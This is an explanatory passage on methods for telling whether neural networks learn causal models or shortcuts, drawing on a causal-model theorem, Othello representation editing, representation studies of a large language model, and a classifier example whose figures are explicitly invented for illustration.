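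Suppose an agent knows which shift has occurred and makes the best choice after every possible shift of this kind. The theorem states that, in almost all environments, its choices then determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its success. If its choices are only nearly the best, they determine an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the choices improve.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent switches from one action to another. In a simplified example, treating a patient scores 3 points more than not treating after shift A, but an unknown *x* points less after shift B. If A occurs with probability *q* and B otherwise, treatment is the better choice when 3*q* is greater than *x*(1 − *q*). If the agent switches at *q* = 0.4, *x* must be 2 (3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6). By trying many such mixtures, an observer can work out how the variables affect one another.

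A network that fails after a shift may still have a good causal model but not use it. The theorem shows that success requires such a model, not that having one guarantees success.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions:

- The agent has to do well after shifts to every relevant variable. A network that passes the dozen tests its developers thought of may have a much less complete model, or none.
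- The agent's choice can't change the part of the environment that determines its success. This covers classifying a photograph but not playing a game or steering a robot. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on agents whose choices do have such effects.
- "Learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. A gigantic list of the best action for every situation and shift would qualify, though few people would say that the list understood anything.

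Richens and Everitt also draw a conclusion that supports the rational-learner reading. If the training data don't determine what causes what, a learner with only those data can't be sure of doing well after every shift. For example, observations of two linked variables usually fit either direction of cause and effect. A network trained on such data may fail after a shift even if it learned everything it could from them.

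### Changing what the network represents

The last test in the table changes a network's internal activity, as patching does. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier experiment of this kind on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The network's internal activity represented the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in the training data. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves.

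Othello networks can use the board to predict moves and still treat different boards alike when they learn a new task. These findings are compatible because the two experiments test different things, but they support different answers to whether "the network understands the board."

Most evidence about the inside of larger models doesn't include this kind of test. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles similarly when they require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. In 73.4 percent of comparisons, a puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure was still 71.6 percent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. But they note that they haven't shown that the model relies on this organisation. To test that, researchers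 could shift the representation of a "move" puzzle towards those of "recolour" puzzles and see whether the model starts recolouring.

The same caution applies to evidence for a shortcut. After a network had learned to detect closed outlines, Funke and colleagues trained a second network on the same task that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It reached nearly 90 percent accuracy, apparently by looking for loose ends on short lines, so the task could mostly be solved without tracing the outline. But when the researchers shortened other lines in the image, the second network failed and the original didn't. So although the shortcut worked, the original network probably didn't rely on it much.

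### An invented classifier

The numbers in this example are made up. A company trains a language model to mark customer messages as urgent if they describe a danger. In the training data, the description matches the label 95 percent of the time, and exclamation marks match it 90 percent of the time. The two are independent given the label, so an ideal learner would follow the description whenever they conflict. Unless the table says otherwise, each score is the share of these conflicts in which the answer follows the description.

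The results could mean that the model detects danger but gives exclamation marks too much weight, or that it only detects alarming words such as "fire" and "gas".

| Test | Invented result | If the model recognises danger | If it only recognises alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an ideal learner | Model 55%, ideal learner 100% | It gives punctuation too much weight | Some of the words are less reliable than punctuation, so following punctuation was often sensible |
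| 200 counterexamples | Rises to 90%; a network with no earlier training reaches 52% | They correct the weights | They give more weight to words it already knew |
| Messages in which capital letters mislead, before and after the repair | 58%, then 61% | Capitals are a separate shortcut that nobody corrected | The same |
| Instruction to consider only danger | Rises from 55% to 75% | It now knows what matters | The instruction makes alarming words count for more |
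| People with the same examples | 70% | They weigh the same information better | They understand danger and the model doesn't |
| Reversing an internal variable that tracks danger | Changes 40% of answers; a random change of the same size changes 10% | The variable stands for danger | The variable stands for alarming words |

If the model recognises danger, both the skeptical reading and the rational-learner reading are wrong about this model, the second because the model relied on punctuation more than the evidence justified. If it recognises only alarming words, the skeptical reading is right that it doesn't understand the task, though the model may still have learned sensibly from the cues it could extract. Running the same six tests on more messages of the same kind wouldn't show which it recognises, because danger and alarming words would still occur together.

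To separate the two readings, the company needs messages that contain an alarming word or describe a danger, but not both. "My fire alarm arrived in the wrong colour" only contains an alarming word, while "the baby won't wake up and we all have headaches" only describes a danger. After the repair, a model that recognises danger should get most such messages right, and a model that goes by alarming words should get most of them wrong.
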